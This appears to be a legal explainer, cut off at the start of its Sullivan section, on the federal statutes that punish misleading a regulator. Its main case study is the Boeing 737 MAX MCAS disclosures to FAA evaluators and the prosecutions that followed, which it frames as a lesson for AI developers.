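# Misleading safety regulators about software: what the Boeing 737 MAX case means for AI developers

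## How deceiving a regulator becomes a federal crime in the United States

In January 2021, US prosecutors charged Boeing with a crime over what its employees had told a regulator about the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people, but the charge was for the deception, not the deaths. AI developers also describe their software to governments. Could prosecutors bring the same charge against one of them?

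US law has no single offence of lying to a regulator, so prosecutors choose among several statutes, most of them old and very general. These statutes are useful because charges aimed at the harm itself are hard to win. After a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people, Indiana prosecutors tried Ford for reckless homicide, arguing that executives knew of the defect and accepted the danger to save money. The jury acquitted the company. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability and generative AI, treats the case as a sign of how difficult such charges are to prove. In a deception case, prosecutors must prove what people at the company knew and what they told the agency, but not that anyone foresaw a death.

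### Conspiracy to defraud the United States

The Justice Department's charging document, *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2021), accuses Boeing, in a single count, of conspiring to defraud the United States by using dishonest means to obstruct the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group evaluating the aircraft. The charge falls under section 371 of Title 18, the federal criminal code, which forbids two or more people to conspire either to commit another federal offence or to defraud the government or one of its agencies "in any manner or for any purpose". Boeing's case rested on the second part, which lawyers call the defraud clause.

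Prosecutors must prove four things under that clause: an agreement, an aim of obstructing a lawful function of the government, deceitful or dishonest means, and at least one "overt act", a step that a conspirator took to carry out the agreement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has a model jury instruction on the offence, *Conspiracy to Defraud the United States*. Under it, the agreement need not be formal, and the overt act can be lawful in itself. One of the two overt acts in the Boeing charge was an email sending airlines an FAA report. Prosecutors also need not show that the plan succeeded, because the crime lies in the agreement.

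In federal law, defrauding the United States covers more than cheating it out of money. This matters because an aviation regulator loses no money when it receives a false description of software. In *Haas v. Henkel* (1910), the defendants were accused of arranging for a statistician at the Department of Agriculture to leak official cotton-crop reports before publication, and to falsify one of them, so that they could speculate on the cotton market. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to suffer a financial loss. The clause covered any conspiracy to impair, obstruct or defeat the lawful function of a department, and publishing fair and accurate crop reports was such a function. The appeal was about where to try Moses Haas, and two justices wrote separately. One doubted that the indictments were sound, and the other reserved judgment on whether the facts amounted to fraud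 on the United States at all.

Taken literally, the *Haas* formula would make any joint effort to hinder the government a crime. The Supreme Court limited it in *Hammerschmidt et al. v. United States* (1924). Prosecutors, relying on *Haas*, had convicted thirteen people of defrauding the United States for their part in handbills urging men to refuse to register for military service. The Court reversed the convictions. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for the Court that to defraud the government means primarily to cheat it out of property or money, but also means to obstruct a lawful function "by deceit, craft or trickery, or at least by means that are dishonest". Open defiance does not meet that definition, so a company that flatly refuses to hand a document to a regulator may break some other law but does not defraud the government. It would do so if its staff agreed to hand over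 a doctored copy.

*Dennis v. United States* (1966) shows the elements at work. Federal law at the time denied a union the services of the National Labor Relations Board unless each of its officers had filed an affidavit denying Communist ties. According to the indictment, four union officials pretended to resign from the Communist Party, kept up their ties to it, and filed the affidavits. The agreement was the plan among the officials and their associates. The function was the board's control over which unions could use it, the dishonest means were the affidavits, and the filing of any one of them could serve as the overt act. Each false affidavit was also an offence on its own, yet the Supreme Court held that the conspiracy charge was proper, because the whole course of conduct amounted to fraud on the United States. (It reversed the convictions on a separate point, the defence's access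 to grand jury testimony.)

The defendants in *Dennis* also argued that the affidavit law was unconstitutional. The Court declined to consider that argument from people accused of lying to get around the law. Three years later, in *Bryson v. United States*, it likewise held that a person who lied in the affidavit could be guilty under the false-statement statute whether or not the government had the right to demand it. So a company that thinks a disclosure law is invalid can sue, or openly refuse to comply and take the consequences, but it cannot lie and then defend itself by challenging the law.

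Critics of the defraud clause mainly argue that it is too vague. Congress did not define "defraud" or list the functions that the clause protects, and prosecutors need not show that either the goal or the means was illegal under any other law. Critics say this lets prosecutors bring felony charges for conduct that Congress chose not to criminalize. Concord Management and Consulting, a company charged over an online campaign to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election, made this argument in 2018. Judge Dabney Friedrich of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected it in *United States v. Concord Management and Consulting LLC*. Friedrich reasoned that the company had fair notice because courts had read the clause the same way since at least 1924. Prosecutors also had to prove deceit and an intent to obstruct a government function that the defendant knew about.

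Defendants have won on both of those requirements. In one case that Friedrich's opinion discusses, sellers of wine grapes passed off a cheap variety as a more expensive one. Prosecutors argued that the buyers would then send false reports to the federal agency that regulated wine labels. The appeals court found no proof that misleading the agency was part of the plan rather than a side effect of cheating the buyers. In *United States v. Caldwell* (1993), the Ninth Circuit reversed a tax conviction because the jury had not been told that deceit was an element of the crime. The Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. § 371—Conspiracy to Defraud the United States*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, warns of a 1989 conviction that failed because the government's use of the clause had caused "great confusion" about which conduct was illegal.

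The courts' reply is convincing where someone told a plain lie, since anyone who deliberately lies to an agency has enough warning that the conduct may be criminal. It is weaker where the charge rests on an incomplete answer. Friedrich accepted that a failure to disclose counts as deceit only if the law required disclosure. The opinion added that, because prosecutors had described the obstructed function as administering disclosure requirements, they might have to prove at trial that those requirements applied to what Concord's side had agreed to do.

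The broad reading has some support from Congress. The drafters of the modern section added the words "or any agency thereof" to reflect court rulings, according to a revision note in the U.S. Code that cites *Haas*. Concord nonetheless preserved the argument that *Hammerschmidt* was wrong and that the clause should cover only losses of money or property. Only the Supreme Court could accept that argument, because lower courts must follow its precedents.

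### Lies, half-truths and silence

One person acting alone can commit the false-statement offence, section 1001 of Title 18. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), a guide by the office that briefs Congress on law and policy, explains what the offence requires. The matter must fall within the jurisdiction of the federal government, which means only that a federal agency has power to act in it. Several appeals courts have applied the offence to statements made to state or local bodies about matters involving federal money or federal rules. The person must also act "knowingly and willfully", meaning that they knew the statement was false, or deliberately avoided finding out, and knew that their conduct was unlawful in a general sense.

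The fact must also be material, which means capable of influencing the decision of the person or agency addressed. A false statement can be material even if the official who received it knew it was false. A later correction does not undo the offence, though a very quick one may weaken the proof of materiality. However, Friedrich held that prosecutors charging conspiracy under the defraud clause do not have to prove materiality.

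An outright lie is the simplest case. If a company reports a test that nobody ran, the statement is false, and it doesn't matter whether any rule required the company to mention the test.

Half-truths are harder to prosecute than false statements. In *Thompson v. United States* (March 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 1014, which forbids false statements made to influence certain federal agencies and lenders, does not cover statements that are misleading but true. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $110,000 from a bank, then another $20,000, then another $89,000. When the bank failed and a federal agency took over the loans, Thompson disputed the bill and told the agency's loan servicer that he had borrowed $110,000, which was true but left out the later loans. A jury convicted him under section 1014, and the lower courts upheld the verdict because they considered misleading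 statements enough. The Supreme Court disagreed because "false" means "not true", and a misleading statement can be true. For example, as discussed at oral argument, a doctor who truthfully claims to have performed an operation a hundred times, but omits that 99 of those patients died, has misled the listener without saying anything false.

After *Thompson*, prosecutors may still be able to charge some misleading statements. The justices agreed that context matters, because the same words can be a false answer to one question and a true answer to another. They sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Thompson's words were false in context. The ruling also interpreted section 1014, not section 1001. Section 1001 covers statements that are "false, fictitious, or fraudulent", and the word "fraudulent" gives the government an argument it lacked under section 1014. The law firm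 Cadwalader's *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability* says the ruling could affect cases under similar statutes, and section 1001 is an obvious candidate.

Prosecutors can also charge a half-truth, and can only charge silence, under the part of section 1001 that punishes falsifying, hiding or covering up a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device". Courts have required a specific duty to disclose the fact, though the provision does not mention one. The Congressional Research Service reports that a statute or regulation requiring particular information for a particular recipient is specific enough, but federal employees' general ethical obligation to report waste and fraud is not. A partial answer on an application form can be concealment if the form required the whole answer, according to the Justice Department's *Concealment--Failure to Disclose*,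 another archived page for prosecutors. Badly drafted questions help the defence, because nobody can knowingly give a false answer to a fundamentally ambiguous question.

Half-truths are easier to prosecute under the conspiracy offence than under the false-statement offence, because conspiracy to defraud requires dishonest means rather than falsity. Two employees who agree to mislead an agency with carefully chosen true statements are therefore at risk under section 371, even if neither has made a "false statement" in the sense of *Thompson*. Under either offence, silence alone can be a crime only if there is a duty to disclose.

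### Obstruction and wire fraud

Two further statutes apply when an agency is already looking into something or when someone tampers with records. Section 1505 punishes anyone who corruptly obstructs, or tries to obstruct, a proceeding pending before a federal agency, ordinarily with up to five years in prison. It covers half-truths because the definition of "corruptly" includes making "a false or misleading statement". In *Thompson*, the Supreme Court cited that definition to show that Congress explicitly forbids misleading statements when it wants to. The definition also includes withholding or concealing information with an improper purpose. Because the statute requires a pending proceeding, a routine exchange with an agency that has opened no formal matter may not qualify.

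Section 1519 makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record or document with intent to impede or influence an investigation or the proper administration of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. It applies even if the matter has not begun, as long as the person acted in contemplation of it. The maximum sentence is 20 years, compared with five for an ordinary false statement.

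Wire fraud under section 1343 is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception using electronic communications across state lines, so a lie that only impairs the agency's judgment does not easily fit.

### From an employee's lie to a company's penalty

Under federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes that its employees, officers or agents commit within the scope of their authority and at least partly for the company's benefit, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senior managers need not have ordered the crime or known of it. A mid-level employee whose job includes writing to the regulator can therefore make the company guilty by lying to help its product. Courts have upheld section 1001 convictions of corporations on this basis. Whether prosecutors may combine what several employees each knew, when none of them knew enough to be guilty alone, is disputed.

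If the company pleads guilty or is found guilty at trial, a judge sentences it. For a section 1001 offence, an organisation's fine can reach $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater. A conviction can also endanger the company's government contracts.

Most large companies try to settle before that point. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a charge in court but suspend it for a set period, often about three years. The company typically admits to a statement of facts, pays a penalty and promises to cooperate and improve its internal controls. If it keeps its promises, prosecutors drop the charge and the company has no conviction. Prosecutors can revive the case and use the admissions if the company breaks its promises. A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) contains similar promises, but prosecutors file no charge, so there is no case for a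 judge to supervise.

A civil penalty is money that an agency or the Justice Department's civil lawyers seek under a regulatory statute, and it does not require a crime. The standard of proof is usually lower than in a criminal case, and some of these statutes do not require intent. Under federal election law, for example, Friedrich noted that a failure to report spending can bring a civil penalty even when not willful, while the criminal penalties require willfulness.

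## Boeing: flight-control software described wrongly to FAA evaluators

Boeing never stood trial, but the facts behind the charge are unusually well established because the company accepted them as true. They appear in a 54-paragraph Statement of Facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, filed in January 2021. Boeing also promised not to contest them if prosecutors ever revived the case.

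### How MCAS changed after the briefing

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, fuel-efficient plane from Airbus. The MAX saved fuel with larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, but their size and position changed how the plane handled. In a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew turn at about 60 to 80 percent of the speed of sound (Mach 0.6 to 0.8), the nose tended to rise. Airline pilots would not expect to fly such a turn with passengers aboard, but the FAA could refuse to approve a plane that handled badly in one. So Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS could activate only during a high-speed wind-up turn.

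Two FAA groups with separate reporting lines made separate decisions about the plane. One decided whether it met airworthiness standards. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group (the "FAA evaluators"), decided how much training pilots needed to move from the 737 NG to the MAX. The evaluators chose one of five training levels, A to E, and published their choice in the Flight Standardization Board report. The report also contained information about the plane's systems that Boeing had to put into the manuals and training materials for US airlines. If a system was missing from the report, pilots might never read about it.

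Boeing split the work similarly. A team of technical pilots supplied the evaluators with information, while a different group dealt with the airworthiness staff. In June 2015, the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner ("Boeing Employee-1" in the Statement of Facts), and other employees told the evaluators in a briefing that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn.

Boeing then widened the range of speeds at which MCAS could activate. When the plane registered a high angle of attack (a steep angle between the wings and the oncoming air), MCAS could now activate from about Mach 0.2 to 0.8. Mach 0.2 is about 150 miles an hour near the ground, so the new range included takeoff and landing speeds. Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but did not tell the evaluators.

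### Why the training level mattered

A pilot could complete Level B training anywhere in a few hours on a computer or tablet. Level D generally required a session in a full-flight simulator, so an airline might have to buy simulators costing millions of dollars and take pilots off paying flights. An airline that already flew the 737 NG would save a lot of money by choosing the MAX over a competitor's plane, but only if the evaluators required no more than Level B.

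Boeing therefore made Level B a stated design objective for the plane. In November 2014, a second technical pilot wrote to Forkner that nothing could be allowed to jeopardize Level B. The next month, Forkner wrote to a colleague that if Boeing lost it, Forkner would personally be blamed for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars." The amount at stake was larger, since Boeing itself estimated that simulator training would cost $243.6 million.

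The evaluators still believed that MCAS worked only in wind-up turns when they gave the MAX a provisional Level B rating on August 16, 2016. Forkner told colleagues that the program's managers were very happy, and noted that the approval assumed no significant changes to the plane's systems. On November 10, while discussing a possible change to another flight control, Forkner warned that telling the regulators about a new difference would be "a huge threat" to the rating.

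Five days later, Forkner was flying the MAX in a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He messaged the second technical pilot that MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2 and added, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. A senior engineer confirmed to Forkner that MCAS could activate outside a wind-up turn.

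Neither pilot told the evaluators. When one of the evaluators asked about the simulator session, Forkner withheld what he had learned in it. On November 17, the evaluators sent Boeing a draft of their report, and Boeing returned it with proposed edits. In one of them, Forkner asked to delete a reference to MCAS, saying it was "outside normal operating envelope", meaning outside the conditions of ordinary flight. He repeated the request on January 17, 2017. The evaluators removed all information about MCAS and published the report on July 5, 2017, with a Level B rating. The manuals and training materials for US airlines then also left out MCAS.

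On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The evaluators learned about the wider range only after the crash. The second technical pilot, who had by then succeeded Forkner as chief, told an evaluator that he had not known about it either. He also caused Boeing to give a presentation saying that the company and the evaluators had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS, without disclosing the messages from November 2016. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people aboard, and the United States grounded the MAX three days later.

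### How prosecutors built the charge

The description of MCAS that Boeing first gave the evaluators at the June 2015 briefing matched the design at the time, so prosecutors did not treat the briefing as part of the crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2021), the formal charge, dates the conspiracy from November 2016, when the two pilots learned that the description was out of date. The fraud was leaving the evaluators with that description and relying on it to get MCAS removed from the report.

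Two Boeing technical pilots obstructed the FAA evaluators' assessment of MCAS, including the evaluators' report and training decision. Boeing admitted that both pilots were acting within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit, which made the company liable for what they did.

The U.S. Department of Justice described the dishonest means as "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions". In a January 2017 email, for example, Forkner reminded the evaluators that they had already decided not to cover MCAS, which was true. He said the reason was that MCAS operated "way outside the normal operating envelope", though he knew by then that the system could activate across nearly the whole speed range of the plane. Because he gave that reason in writing, prosecutors did not have to rely on silence alone. For the omissions, they could point to Boeing's admission that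 both pilots understood they were responsible for telling the evaluators about relevant changes to the flight controls. The case did not require deciding whether that understanding amounted to a legal duty to disclose, which is a harder question.

The evidence that the two pilots agreed to deceive the evaluators looks weaker. The Statement of Facts quotes no message in which they decide to hide anything, and the second pilot's first reaction to the news was that they would have to update a written description of the system. The inference that they conspired rests mostly on what followed. Both were copied on the November 2016 edits and knew the evaluators were mistaken, but neither corrected them. Boeing gave up its chance to dispute that inference when it signed the deferred prosecution agreement. Forkner, whom prosecutors charged separately, was acquitted at trial.

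The charge covers a period ending in December 2018, about three months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. That period includes the time after the Lion Air crash, when the second pilot misled the evaluators about what he had known.

### What the charge left out

The crime was depriving the evaluators of information they needed for their decision, so the charge would have been the same if MCAS had never malfunctioned. Prosecutors did not allege that MCAS was badly designed or that widening its range made the plane unsafe.

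The charge also left out the rest of the FAA, naming only the evaluators as the group whose work Boeing had obstructed. Boeing had told the airworthiness staff about the wider range and could have argued that the agency already knew, but this charge made that argument much weaker. Prosecutors still counted the disclosure in Boeing's favour, as one of their reasons for not requiring an independent monitor to check the company's compliance. Another was their conclusion that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it.

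The charge does not mention the crashes or the deaths. The Statement of Facts describes both crashes, but the only thing it states about their cause is that the evaluators learned that MCAS had activated and "may have played a role".

Relatives of people who died thought this account was far too narrow. In March 2022, they filed the *Victims' Families' Proffer of Facts*, a list of what they said they would prove if the court gave them a hearing. Much of it came from a 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee. The points below are the families' allegations, which Boeing did not admit in the 2021 agreement.

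The families alleged that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off every MAX it delivered if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $400 million. The families also alleged that people well above the technical pilots had foreseen the problem. In May 2013, the MAX's chief project engineer emailed senior colleagues a list of risks to the Level B goal, including an autopilot change that resulted from adding MCAS. A summary of a meeting the next month included a warning that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The engineer told congressional investigators in 2020 that he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for Level B.

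The families said Boeing also pressed foreign airlines not to add their own simulator training. They quoted a March 2017 email in which Forkner wrote that Boeing would confront any regulator who tried to require it. In a message that June, Forkner complained that Lion Air might want a simulator for its pilots.

The families concluded that senior management had taken part in deceiving the FAA. The 2013 emails partly support this, since they suggest that managers knew early on that MCAS could affect the training level. But the emails were written before Boeing widened MCAS's range, so they cannot show that any manager knew in late 2016 that the evaluators had an outdated description. The conspiracy charge required that knowledge, and the admitted facts attribute it only to the two pilots.

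### The ruling that the crash victims were victims of the fraud

The families relied on the Crime Victims' Rights Act to enter the case. The Act gives victims of a federal crime the right to confer with prosecutors and to be told in good time about any plea bargain or DPA. Prosecutors had negotiated Boeing's DPA without consulting the families. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the Justice Department's position was that only the FAA was a victim of the conspiracy.

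The Act defines a victim as someone "directly and proximately harmed" by the offence. Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held a two-day evidentiary hearing on that question in August 2022 and ruled for the families in October. His *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022) connects the deception to the deaths in three steps.

1. If the evaluators had known about the wider range, they would have required Level D training and kept MCAS in their report. Two expert witnesses testified to this, one a former FAA official and the other a pilot with training in recovering from MCAS errors. The evaluators did require simulator training once they had all the relevant information.
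2. Foreign regulators and airlines commonly follow the FAA's lead on training, so the Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities would have adopted the stricter standard too. Boeing had told Ethiopian Airlines in 2014 that it would need no more than Level B.
3. With proper training, the pilots on both flights could have landed safely by using the cutout switches that stop MCAS from moving the stabilizer. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, MCAS had activated in error in the same way, and the crew had saved the plane with those switches after a third pilot on board stepped in to help.

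The government argued that other causes had broken this chain. The Lion Air plane had an incorrectly installed sensor and unresolved maintenance problems. O'Connor answered that an event can have several causes and that the sensor error did not rule out the others. The government also argued that the two pilots could not have foreseen a crash because they did not know how low-speed activation would affect real flights. O'Connor held that they needed to foresee only the general danger that badly trained pilots might crash a plane, which anyone could see.

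O'Connor's reasoning is weaker on the Ethiopian crash. By March 2019, the Lion Air crash had exposed the wider range, and the FAA had issued an emergency directive with some instructions for deactivating MCAS. O'Connor replied that Boeing's employees had kept misleading the FAA, so the agency, and with it the rest of the aviation world, still lacked full information. But the later deception Boeing admitted was mainly about what its pilots had known and when, and the evaluators had learned about the wider range soon after the first crash. A better argument for the ruling is that a short directive does not replace simulator training, which pilots still did not have when the second plane took off.

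The families had to show only that their account was more likely than not to be true, and neither the government nor Boeing contradicted their factual evidence. In a prosecution for causing the deaths, a jury would have needed proof beyond reasonable doubt and heard a full defence.

The ruling did not change the charge. It determined only who could claim rights in the existing case, and conspiracy to defraud the United States does not require a death. Prosecutors choose the charges, and nothing in the Act allowed the judge to add one. In February 2023, O'Connor found that the Justice Department had violated the families' right to confer, through legal error rather than bad faith, but held that the court had no power to review or change the terms of a DPA. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that he also rejected the argument that Boeing remained a threat to public safety. The families did gain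 a voice, as prosecutors consulted them about later deals and relatives spoke in court before the case ended.

### From the DPA to dismissal

The 2021 DPA was meant to last three years. In May 2024, the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached it by failing to run an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's official chronology of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor. The two sides then signed an NPA on May 29, 2025, and prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charge. O'Connor granted the request on November 6, with evident reluctance. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) called the government's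 worry about losing at trial "unserious", given Boeing's signed confession, and criticized letting Boeing pick its own compliance consultant, but concluded that a judge cannot refuse a dismissal merely because he disagrees with it. The families appealed, and a three-judge panel ruled against them on March 31, 2026. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, 2026) held that prosecutors had respected the families' rights over the NPA, that Boeing's breach had made the challenge to the old DPA moot, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The families asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the mootness ruling gave corporate defendants a loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). Curley (2026) reported on May 26 that the court had refused, in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear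 DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. No petition to the Supreme Court has come to light, though one may exist.

### Why the fraud theory was workable

The case ended without a conviction, but not because the fraud theory failed in court. Prosecutors could identify the group Boeing had misled, and even an evaluator who had asked Forkner about the simulator session. That group had to choose among five training levels, so prosecutors could explain exactly why the missing information mattered. The information was also specific enough to check, because whether MCAS could activate at Mach 0.2 was a matter of fact, whereas experts would have disputed a claim that the system was "safe".

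The pilots' written messages may have been the most important evidence, because they showed what the two men knew and the day they learned it. Without the messages, prosecutors would have had a briefing that was accurate when Boeing gave it and two requests to delete a reference to MCAS. A pilot who had never heard about MCAS's wider range could have made those requests in good faith.

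## Individuals on trial: Forkner, Sullivan and the Magellan executives

The case against Boeing never went before a jury, but a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the company's former chief technical pilot, in March 2022. Prosecutors had more success against Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, and three executives of Magellan Diagnostics, which made blood tests for lead. In each case, prosecutors had to prove what a particular person knew while a federal agency was being misled.

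### The charges against Forkner

A grand jury in Texas indicted Forkner on October 14, 2021, nine months after Boeing signed its DPA. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States v. Forkner* (2021), contains six counts under two statutes. Prosecutors did not charge him with conspiracy to defraud the United States, the crime Boeing had admitted, or with the false-statement offence.

Two counts alleged fraud involving aircraft parts, based on emails of July 7, 2017, in which Forkner sent two airlines the FAA evaluators' finished report, which did not mention MCAS. The other four alleged wire fraud, each based on an invoice Boeing sent to one of those airlines between August 2017 and June 2018. The maximum sentence was 10 years for each parts count and 20 for each wire-fraud count, according to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*.

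### Why MCAS was not an aircraft "part"

In *United States v. Forkner* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2022), Judge Reed O'Connor, who also presided over the Boeing case, dismissed the counts of fraud involving aircraft parts before trial. Section 38 of Title 18 forbids fraud "concerning any aircraft or space vehicle part", and Congress defined a part through a list of items that includes engines, propellers, frames, materials, components and related equipment. O'Connor held that this list does not cover computer code, such as MCAS.

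"Component" came closest. O'Connor read it in light of the words around it, which refer to things a person can touch. He also appealed to ordinary speech. If a mechanic plugs a laptop into your car and updates its software, you would be surprised to hear that you had a new car part. Prosecutors argued that the listed items' common feature is that they can affect a plane's safety in flight. O'Connor replied that jet fuel can too, and prosecutors had conceded that fuel is not a part.

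This reading of the list is sensible, but its result is odd. The opinion cites an earlier conviction involving aircraft microchips, so lying about a chip can be a parts crime, while lying about the software running on it is not. The 737 MAX evaluators needed to know about the software.

Prosecutors might have done better to name a physical part, such as the computer that ran MCAS, and argue that the report was false about that part. O'Connor noted that they had proposed no part other than MCAS. He did reject a broader suggestion that the statute covers anything affecting how physical parts work. His ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows the risk of relying on a statute written for hardware. An AI model, which is a file of numbers, would be at least as hard as MCAS to fit into the statute's list of items such as engines and propellers. The conspiracy and false-statement offences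 avoid this problem because they apply whatever the lie is about.

### How the airlines became the victims

Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the FAA evaluators had not paid Boeing anything. Prosecutors therefore alleged a scheme to cheat the airlines by deceiving the evaluators. The airlines were Southwest and American, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth jury finds former Boeing test pilot not guilty*.

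The argument ran as follows. Forkner misled the evaluators, who then published a report that omitted MCAS and required only Level B training. The airlines had to base their pilot training on that report, and the level it required affected what a MAX was worth to them. They paid Boeing tens of millions of dollars without knowing that Forkner had withheld information. If they had known, they might have negotiated a lower price, and at least one airline was entitled to compensation if training went above Level B.

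The weak point in the prosecution's case was that the airlines Forkner allegedly defrauded also wanted Level B training, which spared them the cost of simulator sessions. Prosecutors had to persuade a jury that he was trying to obtain money from Boeing's customers, but much of the evidence showed him trying to secure a training decision from the FAA.

Forkner asked O'Connor to dismiss these counts as well, pointing out that he had not sent the invoices. O'Connor held that it was enough if Forkner could foresee Boeing sending them in the ordinary course of business. O'Connor also relied on a Fifth Circuit precedent that deceiving a regulator to victimize someone else can be fraud. At that stage he had to assume the allegations were true, so he left the evidence to the jury.

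### The trial and the acquittal

Testimony lasted less than three days. Stacey Klein, an FAA official who had worked with Forkner, testified that he lied to her by saying MCAS would never activate in normal airline flying. She also described him shouting and slamming his hands on the table during meetings, Courthouse News reported. Those outbursts may have shown how badly he wanted Level B training, but they were not evidence of what he knew about MCAS.

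To show that Forkner knew MCAS had changed, prosecutors relied mainly on his own words. *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a set of slides by his lawyers, Gerger Hennessy Martin, lists two pieces of government evidence that he knew, a chat and a phone call. In the chat, on November 15, 2016, Forkner told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

The word "unknowingly" helped both sides. It implied that Forkner now realized his earlier description was wrong, and so could not honestly repeat it. But it also implied that he had been honest until that day, and the alleged crime depended on what he did afterwards. The defence told jurors that the message was a complaint about the simulator, not about MCAS. The chat gives that reading some support, because after writing that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator, Forkner added that this was at least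 what a simulator engineer thought was happening. A pilot who suspected a faulty simulator might still have believed that MCAS on the real plane was unchanged.

The phone call was presumably the one to a senior Boeing engineer who, according to the indictment, confirmed that MCAS was no longer limited to wind-up turns. If jurors had been sure that the engineer told Forkner this, they would have found the simulator explanation hard to accept. The defence said that Boeing's engineers never told Forkner about the change, which the company made in March 2016, and that he told Klein what he knew. It also argued that the FAA already knew about the change and that the change was immaterial. Forkner did not testify, and his lawyers called one witness, a Boeing pilot who spoke for about an hour.

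On March 23, 2022, the jury acquitted Forkner on all four counts. It deliberated for less than two hours according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, and less than one according to Courthouse News. Juries don't give reasons for an acquittal, but according to the summary printed with Godlewski's *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*, one juror thought this was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

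### How Boeing could admit what a jury would not find

Boeing's admission and Forkner's acquittal are compatible, partly because the charges were different. Boeing was charged with conspiracy to defraud the United States, which does not require anyone to lose money. A juror could have believed that Forkner deceived the evaluators and still acquitted him, because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to cheat the airlines.

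Boeing's admission was also never tested at trial. Its lawyers agreed to a description of what two employees had known in exchange for a deal that would end the case without a conviction. Forkner had not signed that deal, so prosecutors had to prove his state of mind with witnesses and messages, and his lawyers could argue that Boeing had made him a scapegoat.

When O'Connor dismissed the Boeing case, he reasoned that the signed confession left no serious risk of an acquittal. He was probably right, since a company can hardly disown such a document. But Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer signed it, as Texas Lawbook reported, and neither of them took part in the chat. Their signatures bound Boeing but added no evidence of what Forkner was thinking in November 2016.

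### What the Supreme Court later did to the wire-fraud theory

A conviction of Forkner might not have stood. According to a summary of the New York Law Journal's *Jury Rejects Wire Fraud Charges in Boeing Crash Prosecution* (2022), the government relied on an expansive "right to control" theory, which held that it was wire fraud to deprive a victim of information it needed to decide how to use its assets. The indictment made this kind of claim when it alleged that Forkner deprived the airlines of "economically material information" while they were deciding whether to buy.

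The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the theory fourteen months after the acquittal, in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023). Louis Ciminelli's construction company had helped write the bidding criteria for a state-funded development program in New York, which gave it an advantage in competing for a $750 million project. Prosecutors argued only that the scheme had deprived the body awarding the contracts of valuable economic information. The Court held that such information is not a traditional form of property, and that treating it as one would make almost any deceptive act a federal crime.

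Two years later, prosecutors won a different argument in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). A painting contractor had won public contracts in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The painting was satisfactory, so the contractor argued that the state had got what it paid for. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, holding that a person who uses a material lie to induce someone to hand over money commits wire fraud, even without intending to leave the victim worse off.

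*Kousisis* would let prosecutors rebuild part of the Forkner theory. They would argue that a lie induced the airlines to pay for planes, rather than that the airlines lost information, and they would not need to show that the planes were worth less than the price. The lie would still have to be material to the airlines' decision to pay, but the Court did not settle how strict that test is. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing separately, doubted that the contractor's lies in *Kousisis* would meet the stricter version, under which a lie must go to the essence of the bargain.

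The same opinion limits prosecutors' use of this theory. Money must be an object of the fraud and not a by-product, so tricking a government into issuing a gaming licence is not wire fraud. The Court added that its ruling would not turn every lie punishable under the conspiracy or false-statement statutes into an offence carrying 20 years. A company that deceives a regulator to get a product approved therefore commits wire fraud only if prosecutors can show it also sought someone's money or property. Most companies hope to sell what they get approved, so the dispute will often be about whether those sales were the aim of the lie or a result of it.

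### Sullivan: a breach hidden from an open investigation

Sullivan's prosecutors avoided the property problem by charging him with obstructing an agency proceeding under section 1505. The facts come from the Ninth Circuit's appeal decision, *United States v. Sullivan* (2025).

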